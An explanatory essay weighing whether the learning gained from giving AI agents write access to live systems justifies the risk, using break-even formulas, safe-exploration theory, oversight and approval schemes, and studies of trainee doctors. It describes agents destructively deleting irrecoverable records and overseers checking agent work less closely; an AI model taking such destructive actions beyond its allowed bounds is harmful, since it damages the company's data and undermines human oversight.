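# Does what is learned from giving AI agents risky access justify the risk?

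## The case for trusting newcomers, and how a deployed agent differs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a mailbox or a database. Companies now give agents access to live systems, where a mistake can destroy records or send money to the wrong place. Companies have long given inexperienced employees similar access, partly because those employees get better at the work.

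Suppose a company hires a new engineer and starts using an agent in the same week. It gives both of them write access to its production database, so either could change the live records that customers depend on, or delete something the company cannot recover. After a year, neither has deleted anything irrecoverable, and both have completed many requests. The engineer has also learned which tables are fragile and whom to ask before changing the billing data. The agent runs on the same model as on its first day, or on a newer one that the developer has released to everybody. Apart from the completed requests, what has the company gained from the agent's year?

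The requests an agent completes may be reason enough to grant it access, but their value is separate from the value of what is learned. The learning value of a year's work is how much the knowledge gained from it helps in later work, excluding the value of the year's work itself. If an agent saves a thousand hours of labor but nobody learns anything, the learning value is zero. A trainee may finish almost nothing in six months and still learn a lot that is useful later. A company that cites the saved hours as evidence that the agent is "learning" is counting one benefit twice.

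### The newcomer argument

In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, the programmer Kent Beck bluntly states the usual reasoning about human newcomers. He describes a junior developer as a bet, in which the company invests salary and senior colleagues' attention now in the hope of productivity later. His main advice is to manage juniors "for learning, not production".

Beck is writing about expense. Risky access, meaning permission to act on live systems where a mistake can cause serious or irreversible harm, asks more of the argument. It then holds only under four conditions:

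1. The newcomer improves by doing the work.
2. The newcomer could not get the lesson more safely.
3. Whoever bears the risk keeps the gain.
4. The possible harm is bounded.

Most managers assume that people improve with practice, and research on trainees has tested how much they do. But improvement alone does not justify live access, because the engineer could also learn in safer ways. The company could let the engineer practice on an isolated copy of the database (a sandbox), have a senior colleague approve each change, or provide reports of accidents at other companies. Only what the engineer could not learn in these ways, the live-only share of the learning payoff, counts in favor of using the live database. That share might include how the system behaves under real traffic, which a copy reproduces badly.

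A company can also pay for learning and then lose the payoff. In Beck's illustration, 20% of junior developers leave each year. If a junior needs 24 months to become worth more than they cost, about 36% leave before that point. Shortening the period to nine months reduces that to about 15%. The retained share is the part of the payoff that remains after such departures and after changes of model or supplier. For an employee, it depends mostly on whether the person stays.

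How much harm an engineer can do depends on the company's arrangements. If there are tested backups that the engineer can't reach, the worst mistake may take an afternoon to fix. If the engineer can delete the backups too, the worst mistake may end the company, and one employee's improvement could hardly make up for that. Between those extremes, the company has to calculate whether the learning justifies the risk.

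### What an agent carries from one task to the next

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers set by training. Ordinary use doesn't change them. During a task, the model also draws on its context window, the limited stretch of text it can consider at once. This text includes the request, the instructions and the output of commands the model has run. Anything the agent finds out is added there. When the session ends, the text is gone, and the next session starts with the same weights and a fresh window.

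The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an everyday example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, and Patel rewrites them. Once those rewrites are in the context window, the model begins to make good suggestions, but it loses everything it learned from them by the end of the session. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this with human memory. A language model has no counterpart to the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate. Training adjusts a model's weights much as the neocortex adjusts, gradually.

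The harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions, permissions and stored notes, fills part of the gap. It can keep a memory store, a collection of written lessons from past tasks, outside the model and retrieve those lessons for later tasks. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, has both a harness and a memory store. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session begins with a fresh context window, and knowledge carries over through instructions that the user writes and notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Long projects suffer without such files. *Long-running Agents* borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

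### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose the agent discovers during a cleanup task that accounts marked "inactive" can still have unpaid invoices, so deleting them loses money. The company would want to keep that discovery after the session ends. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) distinguishes three layers at which an agent system can learn: the model's weights, the harness, and the "context", meaning instructions and memory that configure the harness from outside. The people who work with the agent can learn too, so there are four places where the discovery could be kept.

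| Place | The lesson about inactive accounts, kept there | Who usually does the learning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | A line in the memory store that tells the agent not to delete inactive accounts | The customer, meaning the company that uses the agent |
| Weights | Training that makes the model likelier to check for linked records before it deletes any | The model developer |
| Tools and workflows | A delete command that refuses accounts with open invoices | The product maker, who builds the harness; the customer, for its own settings |
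| People's knowledge | An engineer who knows that the agent takes status labels at face value, and who checks its deletions | The customer's staff |

Notes are the quickest to change. An agent can add one while it works, or a separate job can extract lessons from the logs of recent tasks afterwards. Chase observes that such notes most commonly belong to a single user, team or organization, so the customer that ran the risk has the lesson in its own files. But the model may not follow them. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that if two instructions conflict, the agent may pick one arbitrarily. It recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the agent follows longer ones less well. A note about inactive accounts therefore makes a bad deletion less likely but does not rule it out. To block the action whatever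 the model decides, the customer needs a hook, which is code that the harness runs before the action.

Lessons built into hooks, like those built into tools and workflows, are harder to ignore. Chase describes one method for improving a whole harness: run the agent on many tasks, evaluate the results, store the logs, and have a coding agent read them and propose changes to the harness's code. The product maker usually does this once for all its customers. But these lessons can become outdated. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic writes that a harness encodes assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that those assumptions go stale as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, so engineers added context resets to the harness, then had to revisit that fix with the later Claude Opus 4.5.

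Customers have the least control over what an agent learns in its weights. A developer can train a model further on examples of good work, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Either way, the model tends to get worse at things it could do before, an unsolved problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chase notes that a developer could in theory keep a small separate adjustment for each user, but that in practice training mostly serves an agent product as a whole. So if the developer ever trains the model on the company's near miss with the invoices, the company's competitors get the benefit on the same day. Much of this learning also needs no customer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which developers teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet before release.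 A model that updated its weights on the job could combine what all its copies had learned, which no employee can do, but Patel expected in 2025 that this would take years to arrive.

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick estimated in *On-boarding your AI Intern* (2023) that a user needs at least five to ten hours of real work with a model to get a sense of what it can do. That knowledge does not pass easily from one person to another. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *AI & Humans* (2026), cite Harvard Medical School research in which AI tools improved some doctors' diagnoses and worsened others'. They also advise managers to assume that agents' abilities will change much faster than people's, so what an engineer has learned about where the agent goes wrong may apply to a model the company no longer uses.

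### The dispute over the "AI intern"

Mollick's essay advises users to treat an AI model's errors as they would a new worker's, by pointing out the mistake, asking for better work and supplying any missing information. The comparison has since become common in management writing. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, apply it to agents. A manager who treats an agent as an intern provides context, inspects the work closely, corrects mistakes and gradually expands the agent's responsibilities, on the view that it "is still learning the organization". Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, similarly recommends defined roles, clear boundaries, regular evaluation and gradual introduction. Ferrazzi and Smith do not think the comparison always fits. The same agent may work like an expert on a large dataset and like an intern in an unfamiliar situation,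 and a manager who always treats it as an intern may waste time checking work it already does reliably.

*Onboarding an Agent Like a Junior Engineer Is a Category Error* makes the critics' case most fully. It argues that a junior engineer learns from each bug and review comment, and develops a feel for the system that nobody has written down, whereas an agent that fixed a subtle bug yesterday remembers nothing of it today. On this view, a company that plans a "ramp-up quarter" for its agent will see the same mistakes in week eight as in week one. Patience with a repeated mistake makes sense when a person is about to stop making it, but with an agent the right response is to change the harness so that the mistake becomes impossible.

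Some people accept both the comparison between agents and new employees and its limits. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern, but said agents cannot yet do such a job, partly because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

The category-error essay overstates the critics' case when it says that an agent has no persistent store and that all improvement comes from files a human writes and maintains. Claude Code writes some of its own notes. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) notes that an agent can also get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished. None of this changes the model, and the managers do not claim that it does. The critics and the managers disagree mainly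 about whether files and tools around a fixed model can do for an organization what experience does in a person.

Two critics of the comparison disagree about how well written lessons work. Patel doubts that they can carry much of what practice teaches, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play. The category-error essay treats written lessons as better than a junior's memory, because colleagues can review them, track their changes and share them with every other agent at once. Each may be right about a different kind of lesson, since a rule such as "Never delete an inactive account with an open invoice" is easier to write down than a sense that a migration looks wrong.

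Comparing an agent to an intern can also change how people supervise it. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues asked 1,261 managers and executives to review documents containing errors. They told some that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, others that it was a human colleague named Alex, and others that it was an AI team member named Alex-3. Ferrazzi and Smith report that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee". But Krass, in a fuller account titled *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that the differences across the whole sample were too small to be statistically significant. The clear effect was among managers whose organizations already had AI "employees". They checked Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's, and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. This subgroup result needs repeating, but these managers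 are the most likely to be deciding how much access an agent should have.

The practical stake is whether to use staged access, which means widening an agent's permissions as evidence of its reliability builds up. The category-error essay rejects this for agents because they can be fluent for ten steps and catastrophically wrong on the eleventh, so ten clean tasks reveal almost nothing about the next. It is right about ten tasks, since an agent that fails at random on one task in ten will still complete ten in a row about 35% of the time. Longer records are stronger evidence. An agent that fails once in a hundred tasks has only about one chance in 23,000 of completing a thousand without a failure, provided that the model, the harness and the kind of task stay the same. But an agent that destroys a database once in 10,000 tasks would still complete a thousand tasks without destroying one about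 nine times out of ten.

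## When learning can pay for risk: the theory

A company that gives an agent risky access for the sake of learning has to compare the harm it should expect while the agent works with the value of whatever it learns for later work. Suppose the agent does n tasks with the access, and on each task the access adds a chance p of a harm of size L. The expected harm from the access is n × p × L.

Suppose also that the company will later have N tasks in which the lessons help, by g dollars each. Only the retained share of that value, r, counts, and of that only the live-only share, u. Risky access pays for itself through learning only if:

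N × g × r × u > n × p × L

The formula leaves out the value of the n tasks themselves.

Suppose a company gives an agent write access to its live database for 1,000 tasks, each with a 0.05% chance of a mistake that costs $200,000. The expected cost is 1,000 × 0.0005 × $200,000, or $100,000. The company then gains $10 on each of 20,000 later tasks from what it learned and keeps 60% of that gain, or $120,000. If it could have learned all of this only from the live database (u = 1), the access has an expected net gain of $20,000. If it could have learned nine-tenths of it in safer ways (u = 0.1), the live database contributed $12,000 of learning at an expected cost of $100,000. The access breaks even when u is about 0.83.

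People can easily overestimate u, because a lesson learned on the live system looks like one that could only be learned there. They can also overlook the expected cost. About 61% of companies in this position would finish all 1,000 tasks without any harm, and might conclude that the access had cost them nothing. The other 39% would lose at least $200,000. The comparison makes sense only if the company survives the loss.

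### Approval before each action

A middle course between a sandbox and free access is to have a person approve each action before the agent carries it out. The agent still works with real tables and requests, and each rejection shows the people who maintain its notes and tools what it got wrong. The company misses only what it would have learned from the blocked actions, including the occasional good one that the reviewer blocked by mistake.

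We can extend the example with four more invented figures. We learn half as much from the agent's work in a sandbox as from its work with free access, and 90% as much from live work that a reviewer must approve. The reviewer stops nine in ten harmful actions and costs $5 per task.

| Arrangement | Learning payoff | Expected harm | Cost of review | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only | $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
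| Live, with approval | $108,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $93,000 |
| Live, without approval | $120,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

Free access is the worst of these three choices, although it looks worthwhile if the only alternative is to learn nothing. Removing the reviewer brings extra learning worth $12,000 and saves $5,000 in review, but it adds $90,000 of expected harm. The company should therefore apply the test separately to each increase in access, and count only what it would learn from the extra permission.

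If the reviewer stops only half of the harmful actions, the expected harm under approval rises to $50,000 and the net falls to $53,000, less than the sandbox offers. Weak review is a realistic worry because, in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who were used to AI "employees" checked Alex-3's documents less intensively than the unnamed tool's.

### Exploring when some mistakes are permanent

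Computer scientists have a large theory of learning by trial and error. Its central problem is how to balance exploration, trying something new to find out how good it is, with exploitation, doing what has worked best so far. An agent that always cleans up a database with the same slow script will never find a faster one. Theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, the gap between the reward it got and the reward the best choices would have brought, and they usually want the average regret per step to shrink toward zero. Most algorithms achieve this by trying every option often enough to identify the good ones. A bad start doesn't matter, because early losses add little to the average over a long run.

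That reasoning fails when early mistakes can be irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Some theorists assume that actions have no lasting effects. Others assume that the environment resets after each attempt, as a sandbox does but a live database does not. An algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has a low average regret, but it can still do serious harm if each mistake deletes a company's records.

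Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show what can go wrong without that assumption. In their model, an agent faces a series of situations and either acts or abstains. It earns and learns nothing by abstaining. By acting, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as the situation becomes less familiar. They prove that an algorithm that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent can't explore safely, but it may forgo a large benefit by always abstaining. Their algorithm acts only near familiar cases, and stops wherever the evidence already shows that acting does harm.

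A puzzle called "Heaven or Hell" shows why some such restriction is necessary. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the agent can only guess. To do better, it needs information that does not come from trying the actions, such as a list of forbidden commands or advice from someone who knows.

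In the 2024 paper's model, the agent at each step either acts or asks for advice from a mentor, who shows what they would do. The score for a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on it, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these scores, which is its chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe. This goal is much stricter than low average regret, because the total added chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, has to approach zero.

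Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's behavior can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that if an algorithm could learn the mentor's behavior in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, both the added chance of catastrophe and the rate of asking can approach zero over time. The agent relies on similarity to earlier cases. If the mentor approved deleting a temporary table, the agent treats a nearly identical table the same way, but it asks about a table unlike any the mentor has ruled on. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward, in an environment that never resets and where the same situation may never occur twice.

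These results make a good theoretical case for approval and against unsupervised exploration. A person who already knows which actions are disastrous can teach the agent, so this knowledge contributes little to u. Plaut and his co-authors do not think a laboratory can fully replace deployment, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training lacked. But they propose that the agent ask for help in those situations, which it can do without free access.

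The guarantees are weaker in practice than they may sound. They compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor doesn't know that "inactive" accounts can have unpaid invoices, the agent may learn to delete such accounts with confidence. They also require a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. And they concern the very long run. In the 2025 result, the limit on total regret grows as T^((2m + 1)/(2m + 2)), where T is the number of steps and m is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the limit on average regret per step, the agent must run 16 times as long if m is 1, and about four million times as long if m is 10. Liaw and Plaut also note that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor.

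### The value of waiting

A company can also postpone the risky step. Two economics papers showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, had in mind the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

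In an example that again uses invented numbers, a company could have its agent merge two customer databases this quarter, but nobody could separate them afterwards. The merger would bring in $20,000 this quarter. From next quarter, there is an 80% chance that it would bring in a further $100,000 and a 20% chance that it would cost $150,000 because the two systems gave the same ID to different people. A consistency check will show which by next quarter. Merging now is worth $20,000 + $80,000 − $30,000, or $70,000 on average. Waiting, and merging only if the check finds no shared IDs, is worth 80% of $100,000, or $80,000. So the company should wait, even though merging now would be profitable on average.

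A company that forgets about the check would compare merging now ($70,000) with merging next quarter regardless ($50,000), and wrongly merge now. Economists call the $30,000 difference between waiting with the check and waiting without it the quasi-option value. According to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, it arises when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A company that waits without arranging any check gains nothing by the delay. An irreversible action can still be worth taking immediately. If the merger brought in $40,000 this quarter instead of $20,000, merging now would be worth $90,000 and the company should go ahead.

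In this example the information arrives whether or not the company acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. In dependent learning, the information comes only from the irreversible act. An oil company learns whether an offshore structure holds commercial quantities of oil by drilling exploratory wells. Researchers can learn whether forest plants have medicinal uses without clearing any forest. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think independent learning is often more relevant. They say the distinction's practical importance is an empirical matter that depends on whether the information requires development, and how much.

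Their first point is an older version of the live-only share. The second can reverse the verdict on the agent, because a short live trial can be worthwhile for its lessons even if the full year of access is not. Suppose the first 100 of the 1,000 live tasks provide 80% of the learning from all of them. Stopping there cuts the expected harm from $100,000 to $10,000 and the learning payoff from $120,000 to $96,000. Access then breaks even at a u of about 0.10 instead of 0.83.

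### Does learning about AI require using it?

Economists who study the spread of AI through a whole economy have answered this question differently and so reached opposite recommendations. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that one is unlikely, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

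In one of their numerical examples, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the adopting sectors then cannot stop using the technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption is slower for the faster-growing technology because it would do more damage if misused, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the eventual benefits are so large.

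Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, where people can discover a harm only if the technology is used, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Using AI then has an extra benefit, because it reveals harms sooner.

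Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 3 if the technology is harmful, and a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain now. If the planner in Gans's model can learn nothing from using the technology, the planner should adopt it only when the chance of harm is below one in three. If the planner can find out from one period of use whether the technology is harmful, and can withdraw it later, adoption makes sense up to a chance of about 49%.

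When nobody can withdraw the technology, learning by doing is a weaker argument for adopting it quickly, and even in Gans's model the prospect of learning makes an optimist more careful. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% should adopt fully if there is nothing to learn, but only to about 59% in the first period if there is. A planner who puts it at 35% should not adopt at all without learning, but should adopt to about 46% with it. These adoption levels maximize the expected payoffs that Gans states. Two of the solutions printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors and would give different numbers.

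Neither assumption holds everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman describe theirs as mostly a simplification, and concede that early adoption might help society learn and could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well where the laboratory resembles the world, as with drugs or building materials, but expects them to miss harms that arise from how people respond to a technology. Learning about an agent's access involves both laboratory tests and real use. Testing in a sandbox with realistic data will probably reveal that the agent writes bad delete commands, but is unlikely to reveal that staff stop reading its proposals after three months without problems.

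*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models an AI firm that decides how far to scale up a technology it can't scale back, and learns about the dangers both from scaling and as time passes. Without regulation, the firm may go too fast because it doesn't bear the full harm or because it gains disproportionately from success. The paper proves that a regulator can get the best guaranteed result, without knowing how the firm learns, by using an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. Staged access is similar at the scale of one company, with the important difference that a company can usually take a permission back.

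Gans also notes that measures to limit harm reduce both the cost and the value of learning by doing. The break-even test has the same property when the lesson is how to avoid the harm the company is risking. The gain on each later task, g, is then the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by L, so L appears on both sides and cancels. In the running example, the access breaks even if its lessons cut the chance of harm in the 20,000 later tasks by about 8% when u is 1, or by about 83% when u is 0.1, whether a mistake costs $200,000 or $2,000. But if good backups reduce the cost of a mistake to $2,000, the expected harm from the first 1,000 tasks is only $1,000, and the company has little reason to worry about either percentage.

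### What a clean record shows

A company that applies the test has to estimate p, usually from a record in which nothing has gone wrong. If an agent completes n independent tasks without causing harm, a simple statistical rule puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its harm rate at about 3/n. At that rate, the agent would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. The rate is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

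Medicine relies on this rule when a feared side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging evidence on drug safety, describes it as a regulatory requirement for setting an upper limit on the risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked, which is equally true for agents. A company that only notices outages will count no failures for an agent that quietly corrupts one record in a thousand.

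After 1,000 clean tasks, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.3%, six times the rate in the running example. At 0.3%, the expected harm from the next 1,000 tasks would be $600,000. The company needs 6,000 clean tasks to bring the limit down to 0.05%. If the true rate is 0.05%, running 6,000 tasks will cause three harms on average, which would also cost $600,000. Requiring approval is a cheaper way to collect the same evidence, because the reviewer can count the harmful actions the agent proposes and stop most of them. Six thousand proposals without a harmful one support the same limit, as long as the reviewer would have recognized a harmful one.

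The rule applies only to the system that produced the record. If the company switches to a new model, the old record still counts, but for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example of a similar problem, in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a new setting. The new setting is easier than the old, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. If the vehicle has no earlier record, an assessor who starts out 80% confident in it can be 84.4% confident after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises that only to about 89.9%. Beyond that point, more of the old evidence adds almost nothing, while failure-free scenarios in the new setting raise confidence more.

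A new model may be a bigger change than a new setting, because the system itself is different. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying a safety record across a change of software, but they rely on the assumption that the change was an improvement. A new model can be better on average and still be worse at something critical, such as recognizing a production database. It can also make different mistakes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that as the machine-learning core of a self-driving vehicle changes, so do the failures that its separate safety system has to tolerate. Similarly, a hook written to catch the old model's bad deletions may miss the new model's.

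The best use of a clean record is therefore to decide how much access to grant next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which each stage of a vehicle's deployment depends on a cautious estimate of its chance of running without failure for a limited period ahead. The early stages expose few people to risk, and safe operation in them provides the evidence for the next stage. A company using this scheme for an agent would have to go back some stages whenever the model changed.

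### Copies of one agent

One of the best arguments for risky access is that a company can copy an agent's notes, tools or weights to any number of other agents, so one lesson can benefit many of them. Suppose 50 teams each have 20,000 later tasks, and a lesson from one team's live trial is useful to all of them. N rises from 20,000 to a million, so even with a u of 0.1 the learning payoff is $600,000, against an expected harm of $100,000 for the one team that ran the trial.

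This argument supports letting only one team take the risk. If all 50 teams run the same trial, the expected harm rises to $5 million, while the benefit barely changes because the teams mostly learn the same things. The benefit also depends on whether the lesson holds for other teams. A note that "archived" means "safe to delete" may be correct for the team that wrote it, but it could lead an agent to delete the legal records of another team that stores them under that label.

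Copies of an agent also share weaknesses, so fifty of them are likely to respond to the same odd situation in much the same way, whereas fifty engineers have different blind spots and one will often catch what another misses. If a software update creates that situation for every team on the same morning, the company could lose 50 × $200,000, or $10 million. Fifty independent agents with the same failure rate would cause the same expected harm over the year, but their failures would almost never coincide. The break-even test uses only averages, so it gives the same result in both cases, even though a company that can absorb a $200,000 loss may not survive one of $10 million.

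For the same reason, clean records from many copies provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. If 50 copies each complete 1,000 tasks without harm, dividing 3 by 50,000 puts the upper limit at 0.006%, but only if the tasks are independent. A flaw that all the copies share may have gone unnoticed only because none of them has yet met the situation that triggers it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what a cautious assessor can conclude when tests may be correlated. One example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, simple enough that the assessor starts out 70% confident that it has no faults at all. Further clean tests never lower the assessor's confidence that the system is safe enough, but that confidence levels off below what independent tests would justify. Without such initial confidence, which nobody can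 reasonably have in a language model, a long enough run of clean tests can lower the assessor's confidence, since an unbroken run may also be a sign that the tests resemble one another.

Once a shared flaw is discovered, a company needs another design to switch to. Gans worries that market pressure concentrates AI development on a few designs, so regulators may have no good alternative to favor when a harm surfaces. He cites the precedent of nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the industry stayed with those designs over others that might have been safer and more efficient.

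## What studies of human trainees show

The usual argument for trusting newcomers assumes that people improve by doing the work and that the harm they do while learning is tolerable. Medicine provides some of the best evidence on both points, because new doctors can do irreversible harm and hospitals record which patients died, which needed a second operation and often who performed the first.

### When new doctors start work

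In US hospitals, new residents (doctors in specialist training) start work each July, just as the most experienced residents leave. In Britain the changeover comes in August. If inexperience kills patients, deaths in teaching hospitals should rise in those months, an increase doctors call the July effect.

The two main reviews disagree. In *July effect* (2011), Young, Ranji and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and concluded that deaths rise and efficiency falls at the changeover. The larger and better-designed studies were more likely to find this, though the studies varied too much for a firm estimate of the risk. In *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies published through 2019, and 92 of them found no July effect. In the pooled results, the odds of death were 1% higher early in the training year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 5%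 higher. The result for serious complications was almost the same. Zogg and colleagues rated about half of the studies fair or poor, but excluding those hardly changed the estimate for deaths.

An average over all patients can hide harm to the sickest. Jena, Sun and Romley (2013) compared how death rates changed from May to July in hospitals with many trainees and in other hospitals, to account for seasonal effects common to both. In the hospitals with many trainees, the death rate among the quarter of heart attack patients at highest risk rose from 18.8% in May to 22.7% in July. Lower-risk patients did about equally well in both months.

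In July, high-risk patients died at similar rates in both kinds of hospital. The July effect looks strong because the hospitals with many trainees did better than the others in May. One possible explanation is that residents who have nearly finished the year improve the care of very sick patients, and that the hospital loses this benefit when they leave.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *No "July Effect" in the management and outcomes of acute myocardial infarction* (Patlolla, Truesdell and colleagues, 2023) found no July effect on deaths in 1.3 million heart attack admissions, but that result is for heart attack patients as a whole. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* (Celdir, Wehby and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at people with severe complications of liver disease, about a fifth of whom died in hospital, and also found no increase in deaths. It reported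 longer hospital stays, by 3% for all cirrhosis patients and by 19% for the severe cases. The 19% figure is doubtful, because stays in severe cases grew by 1% in teaching hospitals and shrank by 7% elsewhere, which implies a relative increase of about 9%.

Conway, Byrne and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 300,000 admissions in Britain in which patients admitted on the first Wednesday in August, when new doctors start, had 8% higher mortality than those admitted a week earlier. Monthly averages would hardly show an effect that lasted only a few days.

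New doctors do seem to make more mistakes and work less efficiently. Zogg and colleagues list four studies that found more near misses, medication errors or similar events early in the year. *Impact of Trainee Involvement on Outcomes in Acute Cholangitis* found that patients with a bile duct infection were more likely to go to intensive care or onto a ventilator in the first quarter of the training year, but no more likely to die. Zogg and colleagues suggest that senior staff may watch new trainees more closely, nurses may help them, and trainees may be more cautious or have less direct access to patients at first. They also think the July effect may not exist. Either way, the studies measure new doctors under supervision, so they don't show what the same doctors would do alone.

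### How much surgeons improve

Experience may still matter despite the lack of a clear July effect. *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2007) followed 7,765 men whose prostates were removed by one of 72 surgeons. The chance that blood tests would show the cancer returning within five years was 17.9% for patients whose surgeon had done 10 such operations before and 10.7% for those whose surgeon had done 250, a difference of one recurrence for every 14 patients. Some of the difference may arise because surgeons with poor results give up the operation early.

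Results improved quickly for about the first 250 operations. For keyhole surgery on the prostate, done through small incisions, ecancer's *Surgeons slow to learn keyhole surgery for prostate cancer* reports that Vickers's team put the figure at about 750. Few surgeons could perform that many operations during their training.

Patients can be seriously harmed while surgeons are still improving. *Learning Curve and Associated Morbidity of Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy* (2019) examined 646 operations at four European hospitals that had adopted keyhole removal of the esophagus. The main danger is a leak where the surgeon joins the remaining ends. Leaks occurred in 18.8% of patients during the learning phase, which lasted 119 operations, and in 4.5% after results had leveled off. The study estimates that 36 patients, about one in ten of those treated during the learning phase, had leaks that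 fully experienced surgeons would have avoided.

These hospitals were expert centers learning a new technique, so they probably had few people who had already mastered it. A learner with an experienced teacher may do much less harm. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training* reports on 441 robotic gallbladder removals at a teaching center. The surgeons became faster over about the first 29 operations, but the complication rate hardly changed, with 5 complications in 351 operations during the learning phase and 1 in 90 afterwards. However, gallbladder removal is a much simpler operation, and six complications are too few to rule out a real difference.

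Practice doesn't help everyone equally. *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery* found eight studies that tested whether surgeons had got past the period of higher complications. In five, at least one surgeon had not, and four of those five covered 132 to 404 patients each. But earlier skills can carry over to a new technique. *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* describes two studies in which experienced keyhole surgeons started using a robot, and their patients' long-term cancer results did not get worse while the surgeons learned.

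### Supervised stages

Medical schools and hospitals increase a trainee's independence one task at a time. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate developed a widely used scale on which a trainee first watches a task, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee can be at different levels for different tasks, so a resident may repair a simple hernia with a supervisor on call but only assist in removing an esophagus.

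Senior surgeons decide when a trainee advances. *What Is the Influence of Simulation-Based Training Courses*, a review of hernia surgery, reports that senior surgeons can apparently judge well how much supervision a trainee needs. It also reports that trainees very rarely operate unsupervised, and that patients do no worse when the supervision is appropriate.

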